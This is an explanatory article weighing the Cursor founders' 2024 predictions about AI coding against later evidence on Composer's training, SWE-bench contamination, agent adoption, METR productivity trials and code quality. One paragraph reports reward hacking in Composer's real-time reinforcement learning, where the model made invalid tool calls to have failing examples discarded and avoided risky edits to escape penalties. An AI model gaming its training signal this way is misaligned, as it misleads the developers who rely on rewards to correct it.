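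Scaling laws still mattered at this stage. Anysphere gave versions of a smaller model extra training on code with three different amounts of compute, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. Versions with lower prediction error after the code training earned higher rewards after the reinforcement learning. This supports the founders' early belief that better prediction leads to better work, though the evidence is only three data points.

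These are some of the scores from the report, all in percent. Figures in parentheses come from the model's own developer.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |

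Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, which Anysphere built from its own engineers' sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored less than one point above Moonshot's reported score for Kimi. Anysphere says this is because public benchmarks test the wrong work. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks, and has a much shorter description. But Composer had also trained in the software that ran the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that an outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, ranked the next version, Composer 2.5, third on its index of coding agents.

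The report also bears on a dispute about pass@k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one try, but that the original models overtook them when both had many tries. The training seemed to make models better at choosing among solutions they could already find. For Composer 2, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during training. This suggests the model was learning to solve new problems, at least within the number of attempts Anysphere tested.

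Anysphere then trained Composer on real users' reactions, as it had done with Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours. A comparison on live users showed modest improvements. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Reward hacking appeared here too. Anysphere had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making such calls when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write.

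### Compute, ideas or engineering

The founders disagreed about what limited progress. When Fridman asked how they would spend ten trillion dollars, Asif said he would buy as many processors as possible. Lunnemark thought the field was short of ideas and would have used the processors for many experiments instead of one gigantic model. Sanger thought good engineering was scarcer than processors or ideas. He argued that very few people could make a new design run efficiently on thousands of processors, and that making this work ten times easier would greatly speed up research. Asif replied that laboratories had been right to keep scaling while it worked and look for new ideas later.

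Anysphere's experience at first supported Asif's view. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX, the company said that each increase in compute had produced a more capable model and that it was now "bottlenecked by compute". But it had reason to stress compute when announcing a deal for processors, and it had been able to start from Moonshot's trillion-parameter model instead of training its own.

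The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also supports Sanger's argument. In one part of the system, a faster but slightly less exact method of division made training break down after about a hundred steps, a problem that more processors would not have fixed. The partnership combined Anysphere's engineers with SpaceX's hardware, and in July it produced Grok 4.5, the first model that SpaceX's AI unit trained with Cursor, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

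### The contamination of SWE-bench

Truell's claim that SWE-bench had leaked into training data has held up well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that researchers later found models could name the right file without seeing the code up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from outside it. Because the second figure shows how often a model can work out a file's name from the problem description, only the difference between the two suggests memorization.

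OpenAI found more direct evidence in its study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human experts had screened. The company had helped to establish the benchmark and abandoned it on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a fix from only the problem's identifier.

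Besides contamination, OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, which were ones its o3 model often failed. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model could pass these tests by remembering the original fix, but would fail them with an equally good solution of its own.

Estimates vary on how much memorization inflates scores. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the benchmark's creators, who argued that the effect was limited because newer problems were no harder for models than older ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that removing the problems it identified as contaminated lowered the ten leading systems' scores by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. Truell was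 therefore right that the contamination was real, but the leading systems kept most of their scores on SWE-bench Verified without the contaminated problems.

Finding a replacement has been difficult. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Anthropic still uses such benchmarks but excludes problems its models seem to have memorized, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). These faults also weaken Sanger's case for training on code that passes tests, because a bad test rewards the wrong answer.

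### The mathematics forecasts

Sanger expected rapid progress in mathematics because it has better verifiers. A proof checker provides an exact reward, so he thought AI might become superhuman at mathematics without being generally intelligent. He had made his 2022 Olympiad bet with Asif's roommate, a former gold medalist. Google DeepMind's 2024 system worked largely as Sanger had imagined, by learning to write proofs in the formal language Lean.

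In July 2025, a year after Sanger's deadline, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so progress had depended less on a formal checker than Sanger's argument suggested.

Asif's forecast of Fields-Medal-level work between 2028 and 2030 was too cautious. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,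 November 2026). The Fields Medal goes only to people, and Alpöge guided the approach, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof still clearly meets the standard Asif had in mind.

Lunnemark had the better argument in 2024. Asif objected that nobody knew what a path to such proofs would look like. Lunnemark answered that mathematics should be easier to train for because it was an isolated system with a good reward. Sanger, who had made the boldest bet on the Olympiad, said he knew too little about the hardest problems to judge.

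Asif's example, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, still appears to be open as of December 2026. It connects the rational solutions of certain cubic equations, called elliptic curves, with the behavior of a function built from each curve. Mathematicians proved important special cases in the 1980s. Alpöge's proof also settled the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed this by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But the functions in Asif's example belong to a different family, and the conjecture concerns a different property of them.

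## Usage records and trials: how long programmers stay in control

The founders' main forecast about programming is harder to test than a forecast about mathematics, which a finished proof can settle. Truell said he was excited about a future with the programmer "in the driver's seat for a long time", but he gave no number of years. He favored this future because he thought the best engineering involved many tiny decisions about what exactly to build, and hard trade-offs between speed, cost and other qualities. People outside the field, he said, imagine that engineers merely carry out a complete specification written by someone else. Someone who instructs a bot through a text box, the way they might message an engineer on Slack, leaves many of those decisions to the bot. Truell wasn't excited by that, partly because of the delay but mostly because of the lost control.

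His forecast applied only as long as humans designed the software and specified what they wanted, and he exempted a company run entirely by AIs. Read literally, this is almost circular, since people who specify software are already making some of the decisions. The forecast could be wrong about whether they would keep making the small ones. Truell described what he called a fuzzy idea, in which a programmer would read and edit a codebase as pseudocode, a simplified version of the program, while the AI changed the real code underneath. The programmer could still go down to the real code at any point.

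Lunnemark thought an agent suited a well-specified bug. But in much of programming, he argued, people don't know what they want until they have seen a first version, and they need that version immediately so they can start changing it. He also doubted that English would replace code for most work. When he programmed with Asif, he sometimes found it easier to take the keyboard and write an example than to explain what he wanted.

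"In control" can mean writing the code, specifying what it should do, or reviewing it. A programmer can stop writing the code and still specify and review it.

### Reviewing code and finding bugs

Lunnemark called review "the verification problem". A diff works well for a small edit but is tiring to read when a change spans many files. He wanted a model to gray out the repetitive parts, underline likely bugs and put the files in a logical order. Sanger added that when a model has written the code, designers can build the review tool entirely around the reviewer, because it no longer has to suit the author too.

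Changes got larger, as Asif had expected. Lines per pull request among Cursor's users rose 2.5-fold in a year, according to Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026).

Truell said that AI could not take over much more programming unless it could also check the result, and the models of 2024 were bad at this. Sanger blamed their training data, because the internet holds enormous amounts of finished code but few examples of someone finding and fixing a real bug. Asif suspected that the models did notice suspicious code but could not judge how much it mattered. The same flaw can be harmless in a throwaway experiment but take a company offline if it is in a database. Sanger replied that the models still failed when told to be as paranoid as possible.

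The founders discussed training models on deliberately inserted bugs. Truell also wanted to give the largest models more to work with than the code. People, too, often can't find a bug just by reading a file, so they run the program, read its traces and step through it in a debugger. Truell thought some users would pay $50 or more in computing costs to solve one difficult bug.

Agents now work much as Truell proposed. In 2026 Cursor described giving a cloud agent, which runs on its own remote computer, a security flaw that exposed a user's clipboard. The agent built a web page to exploit the flaw, started a server, opened the page in Cursor's browser and recorded the whole attack. Agents also find flaws that people have missed. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used agents to audit the tasks in a benchmark it had built from open-source projects. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026)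 reports that one agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, and that Cognition told the maintainers after a human reviewed the finding.

Sanger's description of models as hopeless bug finders is therefore out of date. But two successes reported by companies that sell agents can't show how often agents miss bugs or raise false alarms, and a team needs those rates to decide how much human review it can safely drop. Lalkaka writes in *Introducing the Agent SDK* that Cursor itself runs checking agents called Bugbot and Security Reviewer.

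### Proofs in place of tests

Lunnemark expected proofs to replace tests for most functions because a proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs chosen for it. The model would propose a specification, and the programmer would review only that. Lunnemark hoped the same would work for whole codebases. He said researchers had already verified systems from C code through the compiler down to the hardware design, and that large codebases also have layers.

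Truell objected that intent is hard to specify. If he is right, a proof that the code matches its specification doesn't show that it matches the intent. Lunnemark thought specification languages could improve, but agreed that the problem was real.

Sanger gave the payment company Stripe as an example of an outside service. Asif suggested that Stripe could write a specification for its service. Sanger doubted that every service would, and pointed out that programs might soon use language models as components. Lunnemark thought one might still prove that a model was aligned, or that it gave the right answer. Asif called that the dream. Truell's objection is strongest here, because a proof of alignment would need a mathematical definition of "aligned", roughly that the model does what people intend, and there is no agreed definition.

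Since then, models have become very good at writing proofs. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than anything an ordinary function would need. But the hypothesis is short and mathematicians agree on what it means, whereas a request for a better settings page comes with no such statement to prove. Programmers also still write tests, and Cognition lists tests "that actually catch bugs" among the things users expect from a coding agent without having to ask.

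### From Tab to agents

In *The third era of AI software development*, a post of 26 February 2026, Truell reported that Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025, but two agent users for every Tab user by early 2026. Agent use had grown 15-fold in a year. Inside the company, 35% of merged pull requests came from agents working autonomously on their own cloud machines. 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud* gives a later figure of 56%, up from 10% in December. Truell wrote that the Tab era had lasted nearly two years and that the next era, in which a programmer directs agents in real time, might last less than a year.

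Lunnemark underestimated how much work people would give to agents, at least for writing code. The logs are weaker evidence about specifying and reviewing it. The ratio counts users, not work, and people may have reviewed an agent's merged pull requests carefully or not at all. Anysphere's programmers also built the agents, so they probably used them earlier and more than most programmers did.

Outside counts show the same trend. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found an agent's mark on 32.5% of sampled public pull requests in late September. That method misses code that an agent wrote inside an editor and a person submitted under their own name.

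In December 2025, Truell was still warning programmers against giving up too much control. He told Fortune (2025) that Cursor let experts work on the details of their code and also ask the AI to do something "end-to-end" where they wanted to step back. He contrasted this with vibe coding, in which people let a model build software without looking closely at the code. He said vibe coding creates "shaky foundations" and that eventually "things start to crumble" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The warning was consistent with his 2024 position, and both suited his company's business.

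### Projects

Cursor launched Projects on 10 September 2026, four weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. A user chats with a coordinator agent, which plans the work and directs other agents, potentially thousands, but writes no code. The coordinator can work for months, run on a schedule and take work from a Slack channel. This is very close to the arrangement that did not excite Truell two years earlier.

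In the interview, Lunnemark described spending about five days on a change that affected the whole codebase, even with AI tools. He wanted to show the AI a few examples, let it change every similar place and have it ask about any new kind of case, which he thought could take ten minutes. Projects does this sort of migration across hundreds of pull requests, but it requires less of the programmer. In *Introducing Projects*, Lindh says the user first agrees on a safe approach with the coordinator and reviews each pull request closely, then reviews less as the fixes hold up. One Cursor engineer has a Project that maintains the company's design system and is on track to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day. The engineer used to review every fix and now checks in "where attention is needed".

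Here the programmer no longer writes the code and reviews only some of it, but still chooses the goal and the method. This is a much looser form of control than the one Truell had defended, in which programmers make "tons of tiny micro decisions."

Lindh also reports that new users of Projects at Cursor merged 30% more pull requests, and that people who mainly used Projects merged six times as many. The second figure is hard to interpret because the most enthusiastic users may already have been the most productive, and because splitting a migration into hundreds of small pull requests raises the count without a proportional increase in useful work.

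### Do longer conversations work better?

Cursor's records are a rough test of Lunnemark's belief in iteration. According to Cursor, about a third of one-turn conversations between people and cloud agents in June 2026 led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Users merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. Together, these rates imply that about 22% of the short conversations and 47% of the long ones led to a merged pull request.

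Lunnemark's argument predicts this, but the figures have other explanations. Some people who send a single message want only an answer, not a pull request. Others leave after a poor first attempt, while those who carry on for 12 turns have usually decided the change is worth having. A pull request could also lengthen the conversation, since a user who gets one on the third turn may spend the next nine asking for corrections to it. The slightly lower merge rate after long conversations suggests they involve harder tasks.

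The short conversations look better per message. A hundred single messages produce about 22 merged pull requests, compared with about four from a hundred messages in 12-turn conversations. Those four may be much larger or more valuable, but we can't tell from the data. A fair test would give people the same tasks and randomly decide who could send follow-up messages.

The heaviest users are also changing how they iterate. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users somewhat above the median. Running agents in parallel lets programmers review one result while waiting for others, so the delay that bothered Truell matters less.

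### Trials of programming speed

Company logs can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI, but a randomized trial can, because chance decides who gets the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in mature projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

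The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. The result applies to experts working on familiar code, who have the least to gain from a tool that explains a codebase or writes a first draft. It also shows that programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so enthusiastic testimonials are poor evidence.

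METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February, where a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

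Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes the measured benefit too small. Some people refused to take part at all, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any single task had taken.

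METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. The higher figures come from assumptions chosen to favor AI, which were meant to show how much the missing tasks might matter.

By late 2025, many expert programmers refused to write half of their code without AI, even when they were paid and could choose their own projects. These refusals are better evidence than the averages for judging the forecast that programmers will stay in the driver's seat.

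Surveys give much higher numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Epoch AI tried to avoid self-reports by studying the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. This result depends on the models' estimates, and the code comes from a team at OpenAI itself.

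### Speed and code quality over months

Trials of single tasks can't show what happens to a project later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

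Using the months before adoption and the comparison projects, the team predicted what each adopter would have done without Cursor. It then calculated

effect = average of [log(actual) − log(predicted)]

Code complexity, a score of how hard code is to understand, rose by about 42% (the effect was 0.348, and e^0.348 ≈ 1.42). Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months and averaged 29% over the whole period. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) hardly changed.

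The team also found that projects slowed down after warnings and complexity built up. This fits the founders' worry about checking code, because the projects gained code faster than developers could keep it in order. The complexity result held after the team adjusted for each project's growth rate.

The method assumes that the comparison projects are similar to the adopters, which no one can fully check. A team that adopts Cursor may be about to start an ambitious rewrite anyway. A settings file shows that someone tried Cursor but not how much they used it, and the comparison projects may have used Copilot or ChatGPT. Half of the adopters had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to large companies. The records end in August 2025, before the stronger agents of 2026.

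### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers may reject code even when it passes its tests. In an experiment that METR (2026) reported in March, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed some human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR measured the models against that rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the SWE-bench tests. Some rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

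The agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, never saw the reviewers' comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, but it shows how much someone reading the code could still add after the tests had passed.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October 2026, tests newer models against similar standards. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover design and thoroughness as well as correct behavior. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total, so a score of 45% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes.

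Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The open model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Anthropic (November 2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people measure such products, but the results it published show that coding agents still need to improve a lot.

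Cognition deliberately leaves some requirements out of FrontierCode's instructions. It says models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and it contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies the required behavior and even the necessary speed. A FrontierCode task might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in neighboring code, and a good solution fixes both. Models also have to reuse the project's existing code and follow its conventions without being told to.

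Truell thought programmers would want to keep making these small decisions themselves, even if a machine could. The best models of late 2026 still get many of them wrong when they work alone, so for now a programmer who reads the code also has a practical reason to stay involved.
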